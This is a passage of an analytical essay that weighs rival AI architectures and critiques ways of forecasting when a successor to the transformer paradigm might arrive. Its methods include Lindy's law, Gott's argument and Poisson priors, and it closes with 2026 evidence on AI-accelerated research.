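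State-space models are the best-tested rivals. Unlike the LSTM, they can process a whole text in parallel during training. The one Freethink describes needed hundreds of changes to its architecture before it roughly matched a transformer.

"An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models" (2024), a larger comparison led by Nvidia, trained transformers and state-space models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The state-space models did as well or better on many tasks, but worse on those that required learning from examples in the text or copying from it, such as looking up a number in a long phone book. A transformer can look back at the exact entry, while a state-space model has to have kept it in a summary of fixed size. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers did best, beating the pure transformer on all 12 standard tasks by an average of 2.65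 points.

Even the LSTM may have lost for a reason that somebody could have fixed. "Were RNNs All We Needed?" (2024) simplified its gates so that they depended only on the current token, not on the memory from the previous one. The network could then train in parallel, about 200 times as fast on texts of 512 tokens. The experiments were small, so they don't show whether it would match a transformer at large scale. But the change was so simple that somebody could have made it in the 1990s, if there had been parallel processors to make it worthwhile.

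These results suggest that modern hardware favours parallel training more than any one design. They can't show that the field would have reached the same place without the transformer, because the people who built the rivals were trying to match it and could use the datasets, training settings and software that others had developed for it. The hybrid's success also suggests that attention is very useful even in much smaller amounts than a standard transformer has. Without the transformer, language models might have been somewhat worse or more expensive for several years, and researchers would probably have kept adding attention to them, as they had since 2014.

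### Luck in nature

*Progression of the Inevitable* notes that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history more than once and getting the same result each time. A rerun could change who designed the transformer, when they did it and which chips they had, but next-token prediction would still work, because the mathematics would be the same and people would write much the same kind of text. The method's success was therefore luck, if at all, only in the sense that nobody knew beforehand how well it would work.

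Some evidence suggests that the success of these methods didn't depend on one lucky coincidence. Transformers, state-space models and hybrids all learn well from text. LSTMs also improve along a power law, though more slowly. Human brains learn language with very different hardware and far less text. It would be surprising if all of these worked for unrelated reasons, so a fairly wide range of systems can probably learn the regularities in language and the world.

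Multiple discovery can't establish how many more methods exist. If five people find backpropagation, that shows people with the right training could find it, but it doesn't make the existence of another method any more likely. The Poisson model can estimate how many possible discoveries people missed, but only by assuming that those discoveries were possible.

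## What do past counts say about when the next one will come?

Even if somebody else would soon have found the transformer, we can't infer from that when anyone will find its successor. Forecasters usually estimate this from the dates of past advances. Depending on which dates they use, the chance of another advance as large as the transformer within five years ranges from 2% to 46%. The extremes come from badly chosen periods, and the better-founded estimates are between about 15% and 35%.

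### Lindy's law

In a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander based each forecast on the date of a single past advance. The transformer was nine years old, so he put the median wait for an equally large advance at nine more years. He dated deep learning to sixteen years earlier, so his median wait for an advance on that scale was sixteen more years.

This is Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will last, at the median, as long again. Here the thing that lasts is the wait for a new paradigm. If a is the number of years since the last one, then

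chance of another within t years = t / (a + t)

Setting t equal to a gives 50%, and setting it to a third of a gives 25%.

| Chance that it has arrived | As large as the transformer (a = 9) | As large as deep learning (a = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander uses the first row to argue that even people who doubt language models should allow a 25% chance that a new paradigm will arrive within three to five years, about as long as believers in language models think AGI will take. In the last row, the same formula gives a 10% chance that nothing comparable will appear until the twenty-second century.

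The answer also depends heavily on which date is used for the last event. If the transformer dates from 2020, when GPT-3 showed that it worked at scale, a falls to six years and the 25% point falls to two. On the fine count, the latest entry is reasoning training, from 2024, so the median wait for the next one is about two years.

### Gott at the Berlin Wall

The law is named after a delicatessen. According to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot chose the name in 1982 in honour of an anecdote about how long comedians' careers would last. The reasoning behind Alexander's formula is closer to that of the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which doesn't mention Lindy.

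Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw no reason to think he had come at a special moment in its history, so there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. Its future would be three times as long as its past at the start of that half and a third as long at the end. Gott therefore gave a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

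The same argument applies to the wait for a new paradigm. Suppose a years of the wait have passed. If the present is not a special time, the share of the wait that has passed is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The new paradigm will arrive within t years if that share is at least a/(a + t), which has a probability of t/(a + t). After nine years, a paradigm will arrive within three more only if the field is now in the last quarter of its wait, which has a probability of 1/4.

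Gott tested the method on all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the 95% range the method gave. Gott also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power that day and put the success rate at 94.55%, with one case still undecided.

These results are less impressive than they sound, because a 95% range runs from 1/39 to 39 times the time already elapsed. For the transformer's successor, that means between about three months and 351 years. The physicist Carlton Caves complains that anyone could write down such a wide range without analysis and be just as successful. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he suggests judging the method instead by the large probabilities it gives to very long durations.

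### What the rule assumes about time scales

Buch, an early critic, pointed out that Gott needed a prior view of how long walls last. If we know that the Wall will stand for 28 years in all, a random visit is equally likely to fall in any of those years. But Gott was reasoning in the other direction, from the date of his visit to the total.

Caves showed that Gott's predictions would be justified by a prior with no time scale, under which someone who knew only that a thing was in progress would have no reason to expect it to last days rather than centuries. People usually know more than that. In one of Caves's examples, a woman is celebrating her fiftieth birthday, and Gott's rule gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a 33% chance of living past 150. In another, you wake up in a locked room beside a timer that will release poison gas after 30 minutes and has already run for 20. The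 rule gives you a two-thirds chance of having at least ten minutes left, although you know that you have exactly ten.

For AI paradigms, the assumption is most clearly wrong soon after an advance. In June 2017, a week after the transformer paper appeared, Lindy's law would have implied even odds of an equally large advance in the following week. That would have been implausible, because research projects take months and the rest of the field takes longer to build on them.

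Alexander's list has four large landmarks since 1950, or one every 19 years. If we knew that this was the true average and that landmarks arrived by a Poisson process, short and long waits would both be less likely than in his estimates. The chance of another landmark within three years would be 15% instead of 25%, and the chance of waiting more than 81 years would be about 1% instead of 10%.

### Why a quiet period lowers the estimate

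Lindy's law seems to contradict the Poisson process, in which the time since the last event makes no difference. Ord shows that the two are compatible if the forecaster doesn't know the rate. Suppose new paradigms arrive at a constant rate, and every rate from zero up to some maximum K is equally plausible. The chance of seeing none in the first s years, averaged over all those rates, is

(1 − e^(−Ks)) / (Ks)

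When s is fairly large, this is very close to 1/(Ks). So if a years have already passed, the chance of waiting at least t more is a/(a + t), as in Lindy's law.

This calculation assumes that the rate is constant but unknown. Each year without a new method that scales makes the high rates less believable, because they would probably have produced one by now. This assumption is much better than Gott's, since it is a reasonable first guess about AI research.

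But Lindy's law works only for a forecaster who has nothing else to go on. Ord stresses that any further information, such as how long similar things have lasted, changes the estimate, and that Lindy's law then usually no longer fits. Alexander has such information, because he lists six landmarks, but each of his forecasts uses the date of only one.

His own list shows how far off the rule can be. After networks with several layers, in 1967, the next large landmark was deep learning, in 2010. In 1970, the rule would have given a median date of 1973. In 2009, a year before the wait ended, it would have given 2051. The rule gave too short a wait for the first half of those 43 years and too long a wait for the second half, as it does for every wait. Ord points out that guessing each year that people have as long left as they have already lived produces as many overestimates as underestimates,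 but the errors are often enormous. An even split between overestimates and underestimates is therefore no evidence that the rule is useful.

### A formula that uses every event

Suppose a forecaster has seen n events in T years. If the average rate is λ a year, the chance of that record is proportional to

λ^n × e^(−λT)

The forecaster multiplies this by a prior, which gives the plausibility of each rate before looking at the record. A common choice when little is known is the Jeffreys prior, which here is proportional to λ^(−½). The product shows how plausible each rate is afterwards. Averaging the chance of a quiet t years, e^(−λt), over all those rates and subtracting from 1 gives

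chance of at least one in t years = 1 − (T / (T + t))^(n + ½)

The prior counts for half an imaginary event, which stops the forecast from being zero when n is zero.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derived close relatives of this formula to fix a problem with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule says that after S successes in T trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (S + 1)/(T + 2). It works for coin tosses, but when it is applied to a span of time, the answer depends on the length chosen for a trial. If a region has had no earthquakes for a decade, the rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade with ten-year trials, and 52% with one-year trials. Treating the earthquakes as a Poisson process removes this dependence. The exponent is then n under Sevilla and Erdil's basic prior, compared with n + ½ under the Jeffreys prior. For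 a period fixed in advance, they recommend adding one imaginary event, which makes the exponent n + 1.

Their version gives Lindy's law for a period that starts just after the last event, when n is zero and the exponent is 1. For the same nine quiet years, the Jeffreys prior gives a median wait of 27 years instead of 9, and a 20% chance of an event within five years instead of 36%. So when a forecaster looks only at the time since the transformer, a difference of half an imaginary event in the prior triples the median.

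The table applies the Jeffreys version to Alexander's four largest landmarks: neural networks, networks with several layers, deep learning and the transformer. The last column also includes his two smaller ones, human feedback and reasoning.

| Period | Large landmarks | Chance of another within five years | Median wait | Five-year chance, counting all six landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, from December 2016 | 1 | 46% | 6 years | 76% |
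| The same, starting one year later | 0 | 20% | 27 years | 67% |
| Fifty years, from 1976 | 2 | 21% | 16 years | 35% |
| From 1950 | 4 | 25% | 13 years | 34% |
| A thousand years, from 1026 | 4 | 2% | 167 years | 3% |

The chances in the last column are higher because they are for an easier target, another landmark at least as large as human feedback. They may not help someone who thinks AI needs another advance as large as the transformer.

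### Which period to use

The formula already accounts for uncertainty about the rate, but it assumes that the rate was constant over the period counted and is the same today. Each row makes this assumption about a different period. Because the rows rest on competing assumptions, averaging them would make little sense.

The thousand-year row is the easiest to reject, because nobody had a computer for most of that time. The ten-year row's 46% depends too much on its starting date, which falls six months before the transformer paper. Starting one year later cuts the figure to 20%. A forecaster who always looked back exactly ten years would go from 46% in December 2026 to 18% in December 2027 if no new method appeared. One more year without a new method is not enough evidence for such a drop. After that same year, the estimate that counts from 1950 would still be about 25%.

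A start in 1950 is the easiest to defend because it marks the arrival of electronic computers, which doesn't depend on when the landmarks happened, and it lets us count all four landmarks. As Sevilla and Erdil explain, an event that opens the period provides no information about the rate, because a period that starts with an event is bound to contain at least one. If we chose the 1950s because neural networks appeared then, only three landmarks would count, and the chance would fall to 20%.

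The choice of prior also matters much less over a long period. Sevilla and Erdil's two exponents, n and n + 1, give 22% and 27% for the count from 1950, but 33% and 56% for the ten-year count.

There are still two good objections to counting from 1950. The first is that the early landmarks were ideas about networks, and neither was a scalable method under the three tests. If only deep learning and the transformer count, the chance estimated from 1950 falls to 15%. The second is that computers in the 1950s were too slow to show whether a method would scale. Counting the same two methods from 2000 raises the chance to about 35%. A later start also crudely allows for a rate that has risen as the field has grown.

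So 25% is a reasonable central figure, but the rate is very uncertain because it is based on only four events. Counting from 1950, a 90% range for the average is one large landmark every 9 to 46 years. The chance of one within five years would be 43% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower. Ord argues similarly in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down a date for transformative AI.

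The figure is also based on the rate of all advances of that size, whereas Alexander's argument is about the particular paradigm that AGI is missing. If only half of such advances would supply what is missing, the five-year chance falls from 25% to 14%. If AGI needs two more of them, as Demis Hassabis thinks possible, the chance of getting both is about 4% within five years and about 13% within ten. Alexander's conclusion therefore holds more or less as it stands if a single idea is missing, but is much weaker if there are several.

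### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The Jeffreys prior assumes almost no knowledge of the rate. In 2021, Davidson built a fuller method for people who know a little about it, and used it to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036. The method uses yearly trials, a starting date and a first-trial probability, which is how likely success seemed in the first year, before any attempts had failed.

Davidson introduced it because Laplace's rule gives absurd results without it. Applied to each year since 1956, the rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The rule's 20% chance of AGI by 2036 sounds sensible, but a method that was so over-optimistic at the start will still be too optimistic after 64 years without AGI.

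If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the simplest version of the method puts the chance of success in the next year, after n failures, at

1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule uses an N of 2, which gives a chance of 1 in 66 after 64 failures. Davidson preferred an N of about 300, which gives a chance of 1 in 364 after the same 64 failures, and about 4% over the 16 years to 2036.

The choice of 300 rests on several reference classes. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest an annual chance of less than 1 in 130. Davidson considered all of these arguments weak and accepted any value from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

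Counting trials by growth in computing power instead of by years raised the estimate to 15%, because compute was growing so fast that many trials would fit into the next 16 years. Davidson weighted the different versions, left some probability that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Davidson's estimates also depended on the starting date, as in the table of landmarks. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, starting in 2000 gave 12%, starting in 1956 gave 9%, and starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, gave 0.2%. Davidson then weighted each year by how much technology improved in it, so ancient years counted for less. This raised the 5000 BC estimate to 5%.

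The same approach can steady a forecast based on a count of paradigms. Instead of adding half an imaginary event, a forecaster could borrow one from a related record. Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families improved about once every 28 years, so the forecaster would add one event and 28 years to the data. The chance of a new paradigm within five years then falls from 25% to 21% using the record since 1950, and from 46% to 22% using the ten-year record. If the borrowed event comes from general-purpose technologies instead, with an average gap of 18 years since the late eighteenth century, the chance is 23% using the long record and 28% using the short one. Neither class is a close match for AI, but the choice between them changes the long record's estimate by only two percentage points, compared with six for the short record.

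Davidson acknowledged that the method leaves things out, most importantly any evidence of how close AI is to the goal. In 2021 this seemed likely to make the near-term estimates too high, because AI was still far from human level. It now seems likely to make them too low. In the version that counts calendar years, six more years without AGI have lowered the chance for the next year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, even though AI has improved enormously in that time.

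### How recent AI forecasts have fared

Too few paradigms have arrived for anyone to have a track record at predicting them. But many people have forecast AI's abilities, and most recent forecasts were too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

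| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters on the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
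| Median AI researcher on a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | solved in about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

The last prediction comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to 75%, and Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. Even so, *AI 2027* is still one of the more accurate forecasts. Todd's own estimate of AI revenue for the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

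These successes and failures are not independent. If AI improves faster than people expect, it will beat forecasts on mathematics, programming and revenue together, so the table shows something closer to one surprise than to five. Eighteen months is also a short time over which to judge forecasts.

Todd's forecasting errors are only weak evidence for preferring the ten-year count, with its 46%, to the longer ones. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between them. The faster progress continued, so the recent trend was the better guide. But each of his trends rested on many measurements, whereas the ten-year count rests on one paper from June 2017.

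Most of these surprises didn't need a new paradigm either. In March 2025, Todd expected progress to come from pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents. All four were already in use and have kept working. The forecasters' main mistake was to underestimate methods they already knew about, so their record doesn't show whether they would also be too slow to expect the next paradigm. It does support Alexander's view that the best way to forecast AI is to extrapolate from the scaling of current language models.

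## Do more researchers, more computing power and AI itself change the rate?

A forecast based on the dates of past discoveries treats every year alike, although far more people work on AI now than in 1975, and their computers are vastly faster. If discoveries depend on effort or computing power, a forecaster could measure the gaps between them in researcher-years or in orders of magnitude of compute instead of calendar years. All three measures give the same forecast as long as effort and compute grow at steady exponential rates. The forecasts differ when growth speeds up or slows down, and AI systems that do research themselves could change the growth rate a great deal.

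### More researchers for the same pace

The best-known evidence that progress takes more and more effort comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measure

research productivity = yearly growth of the technology / number of researchers

The study puts growth in transistors per computer chip at a stable 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, according to Guzey, who has criticised the study. But the number of researchers needed to double a chip's density rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, a figure that Conversable Economist (2020) quotes from the study. At 2014 productivity, a team as large as the industry's in the early 1970s would have raised density by only about 2% a year, doubling it in about 36 years instead of two.

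Some economists think this is the wrong measure. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after 25 doublings, the next one adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. An essay published by the OECD describes the same dispute about farming, where a constant research effort can produce constant absolute gains in crop yields but slowing percentage growth. Guzey adds that nobody counted the "ideas" in the study, which are a mathematical abstraction. So the study shows that an industry can need ever more researchers just to stay on an exponential trend, but not that large discoveries have become rarer.

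Scott Alexander makes a related claim about discoveries in Astral Codex Ten. Later advances may be harder to find, but fields also attract more researchers as time goes on, and he thinks this usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. Suppose each advance requires k times as much total research as the one before, and total research grows at a rate of g a year. Then

wait between advances = ln(k) / g

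If the total research done to date doubles every five years and each advance requires that total to double, an advance arrives every five years. If each advance requires the total to triple, one arrives about every eight years. The pace is constant in both cases because the growth in research happens to offset the growth in the amount each advance requires. If the number of researchers stops growing, each wait is k times as long as the last, where k is the factor by which the total must grow for each advance.

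They don't seem to have cancelled out in AI. Alexander's last three large landmarks came 43 and then 7 years apart. One reason may be that the field's total effort is a poor measure of effort on the approach that eventually won. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), most researchers abandoned neural networks after the book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple ones, and interest revived only in the late 1980s. Total effort by AI researchers would have kept adding up while hardly anyone was working on neural networks.

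Alexander also thinks the number of researchers has grown faster in AI than in any earlier science, so he treats his nine-year median for the next advance as large as the transformer as an upper bound. That is reasonable if a fixed share of the new researchers look for new paradigms, but much less reasonable if nearly all of them refine the current one.

### The compute clock

In a 2025 interview with Patel, the forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu proposed comparing the number of major new AI abilities with the growth in compute. Besiroglu, explaining Erdil's argument, listed playing complex games, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. That is about one "unlock" every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute.

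Besiroglu says compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude in ten years, but also describes this as the growth since AlexNet, which was 13 years old at the time. If the growth took 13 years, compute grew about 5.4-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase took about four years.

Besiroglu estimated that compute could grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable fraction of world output. At the past rate, it would reach that limit around 2029 or 2030. That growth would be enough for one more unlock, but he suggested that AI might still need several, such as coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act on its own, and a full understanding of images and sound. If compute grew by 50% a year after that, the next three orders of magnitude would take 17 years. This helps to explain why Erdil didn't expect AI to be able to do every remote job until about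 2045, even though AI was improving quickly when he said it.

The table applies the same clock to the fine count and dates each method by when somebody showed it worked at scale. It uses rough estimates of the compute behind AlexNet, GPT-3 and the largest language models of 2022 and 2024.

| Gap | Years | Growth in compute | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to GPT-3 | 8 | about 660,000-fold | 5.8 |
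| GPT-3 to human feedback | 2 | about 8-fold | 0.9 |
| Human feedback to reasoning training | 2 | about 20-fold | 1.3 |

The average gap between methods is 2.7 orders of magnitude of compute, close to Besiroglu's figure of three. But the gaps are at least as uneven in compute as they are in years, so the average is a poor guide to when the next method will arrive.

Patel objected that some new capabilities had needed little extra compute. Turning a language model into a chatbot took perhaps 1% more, and early reasoning training also used a small fraction of the total. Besiroglu replied that the requirements look small only now that the groundwork exists. In 2015, he said, building a reasoning model would first have required tens of thousands of GPUs, trillions of tokens of text and ways to make the model fast enough to use. Erdil added that AlphaZero had also looked like a general method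 until people tried it on mathematics, where it didn't work very well.

Both sides have a point, but events since then have favoured Patel. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, report that public models now succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At the earlier growth rate, training compute would have grown only about 15-fold in that time, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Besiroglu wanted to see long tasks of every kind, including unfamiliar video games, so this is only part of the unlock he described, but it arrived well before compute would have grown by three orders.

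### Cheap to find, expensive to prove

Finding a new AI method may not take much compute, even though AI abilities need a lot of it. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet used two GPUs of its time, and that the 64 GPUs used for the transformer paper are equivalent to about two of today's. He also thinks the reasoning in o1 was not the most compute-heavy project in the world.

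"Attention Is All You Need" put the training compute for its largest model at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100, a GPU Nvidia introduced in 2022, could repeat that training in about 16 hours at 40% of its peak speed. Patel mentioned public estimates that a company like OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. At $3 per GPU-hour, $5 billion would buy about 100 million training runs of that size. A large laboratory clearly has enough compute to try another idea that is as cheap to test as the transformer was.

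GPT-3, which showed what the transformer could do at scale, took more than 13,000 times as much compute as the model in the original transformer paper. The compute clock is therefore a better fit for the dates when methods were proved at scale than for the dates when people thought of them. These dates are connected, though, because few people take up an idea that nobody can demonstrate. Sutskever says people had pretty good ideas in the 1990s but could show only very small demonstrations, which convinced nobody. Compute was the bottleneck then, and he believes ideas are the bottleneck now.

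If he is right, another thousandfold increase in compute would do less for discovery than the last one did. It would still help researchers find methods whose advantage appears only at scale. Small experiments can't find those, however many are run, and one large experiment may use up the budget for thousands of small ones.

### Concentration on one approach

Sutskever blames the shortage of ideas on the success of scaling, which he says "sucked out all the air in the room" and led everybody to do the same thing. Koch and Peterson trace this pattern further back, using interviews, archives and estimates of how many papers researchers published on each family of methods from 1993 to 2018.

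In their account, American funders gave AI researchers large grants and little supervision until the late 1980s, and the field split into rival camps that couldn't agree on what counted as progress. Officials then introduced benchmarks, which are shared tests that give every program a score. These made progress easy to see, and for two decades several kinds of method were competitive. Decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models were each fashionable for a time, while neural networks were hard to train and fell out of favour.

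After AlexNet won its benchmark in 2012, publications on deep learning grew rapidly while those on the other methods stayed flat. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. If a paper's value depends on beating the best score, its author's safest plan is to make a small change to the method that holds the record. Large companies have a similar incentive. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is "really unpredictable".

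This is good evidence that the field narrowed, but weaker evidence that it now explores less. Publications on other methods stopped growing, so their share of the field shrank while the amount of work on them stayed about the same. If the chance of finding a new paradigm depends on how many people work outside the dominant one, that chance may have changed little. The data end in 2018, and they can't show how many talented people would have tried something else if deep learning had been less rewarding.

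Benchmarks have also helped new methods to spread. Deep learning was unfashionable in 2011, but one result on a shared test changed most researchers' minds within about a year. Koch and Peterson themselves argue that AI made its fastest progress after, and largely because, it gave up open-ended exploration for narrow tests. In the 1960s and 1970s, the field had many ideas but no way to settle which of them worked.

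Laboratories have continued to concentrate on language models. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave two reasons in Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* for stopping the company's work on video generation: he was sure that text models would reach AGI, and OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two most important products. But The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers think language models are a dead end and are pushing for new architectures.

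Alexander thinks leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models still improve with more compute. François Chollet, a deep learning researcher, similarly told Koch and Peterson that people will develop new directions when the current approach stalls. The rate of discovery would then depend on how well current methods are working. The nine years since the transformer would be weaker evidence that a successor is hard to find, because few people with large budgets have needed one. If scaling stalled, the search would probably intensify, and a forecast that assumed a fixed rate would predict the next method too late.

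### AI and routine research

AI agents could add far more research effort than universities can by training people. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

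| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and tests | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models | 25% |

All of these are parts of routine research. They matter for building and testing a new paradigm, but they don't include thinking of one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), describing an earlier OpenAI report, says that the use of agents had increased at every stage of research up to August, but that agents still rarely did high-level planning.

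Faster routine work doesn't speed up the whole project by the same factor. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of engineers' time, making it instant can only double their speed. A reader of an essay by Kwa, a METR researcher, made this point about Anthropic's engineers. The scarcity of good ideas may be a worse limit. People can test more ideas than before, but if the share of good ones hasn't risen, most of the extra code is wasted.

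The change in overall pace differs between laboratories, and the largest measured speed-up is at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks with the company's internal data, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the figure was 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. By that estimate, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

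This surprised even specialists. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

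OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. Its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for leading models from late 2024. Yet each researcher now runs many times as much agent work as in the spring.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International. Something may have changed, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the phrase loosely. The October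 report is better evidence because it included measurements.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy, real work. It finds that the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This criticism applies less to METR's study of Anthropic, which compares rates of improvement on one index, but it is a reason to doubt that a doubling on the index means twice as much useful research.

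### Could AI find a new paradigm?

Finding a new paradigm takes judgement about which questions are worth years of work, and AI is weaker at this. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article explains that the weakness might persist because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer quickly, and the value of a research direction may take years to become clear. The transformer's value became clear only after three years, with GPT-3.

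Epoch AI found similar faults in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), a trial of six recent models on tasks from its own research. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A laboratory that used such models to choose among new ideas could end up with an even narrower field than Koch and Peterson describe.

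The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later in November, those who worked on pre-training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. This evidence is a handful of recollections about improvements to an existing paradigm.

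Machines have already invented parts of a learning method. In reinforcement learning, people normally write the rule that turns an agent's experience into training targets, such as the formula for Q-learning. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) instead used a second neural network to produce the targets, and trained that network to raise the scores of the agents learning from them. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, beat every existing rule on a standard set of 57 Atari games. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on tests that were not used to discover it.

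A learning rule is much more central to a paradigm than monitoring a training run is. But the researchers supplied the neural networks, the gradient descent, the games and the definition of success, so the machine searched within a paradigm that people had chosen. The Atari scores also don't show whether such a rule would improve a language model.

Mathematics provides stronger evidence that AI can find ideas that experts have missed, though the first results were modest. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, counted 11 of Paul Erdős's problems solved with AI involvement in the six weeks after Christmas, which the mathematician Terence Tao described as "lowest hanging fruit". Later results don't fit that description. In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three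 or more dimensions. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. In September, according to Todd, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

These results make it hard to argue that AI can only do routine work. They differ from a new paradigm because mathematicians had already stated the problems exactly and could recognise a correct answer, whereas nobody in 2016 had written down the problem that the transformer solved.

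Part of the search for a new paradigm can be set up like a mathematical problem, though. A laboratory could give its agents a fixed collection of text and a fixed amount of compute, and ask them for an architecture that reaches a lower loss. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was already large at 10^17 FLOP, which takes a modern GPU about four minutes. Agents that tried thousands of designs could hardly have missed that lead if one of them had thought to remove the running memory.

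Reasoning training would have been harder to find this way because it would probably have failed a test on a small model. AI is therefore likely to speed up the search for better architectures sooner than the search for new kinds of training that work only on large models.

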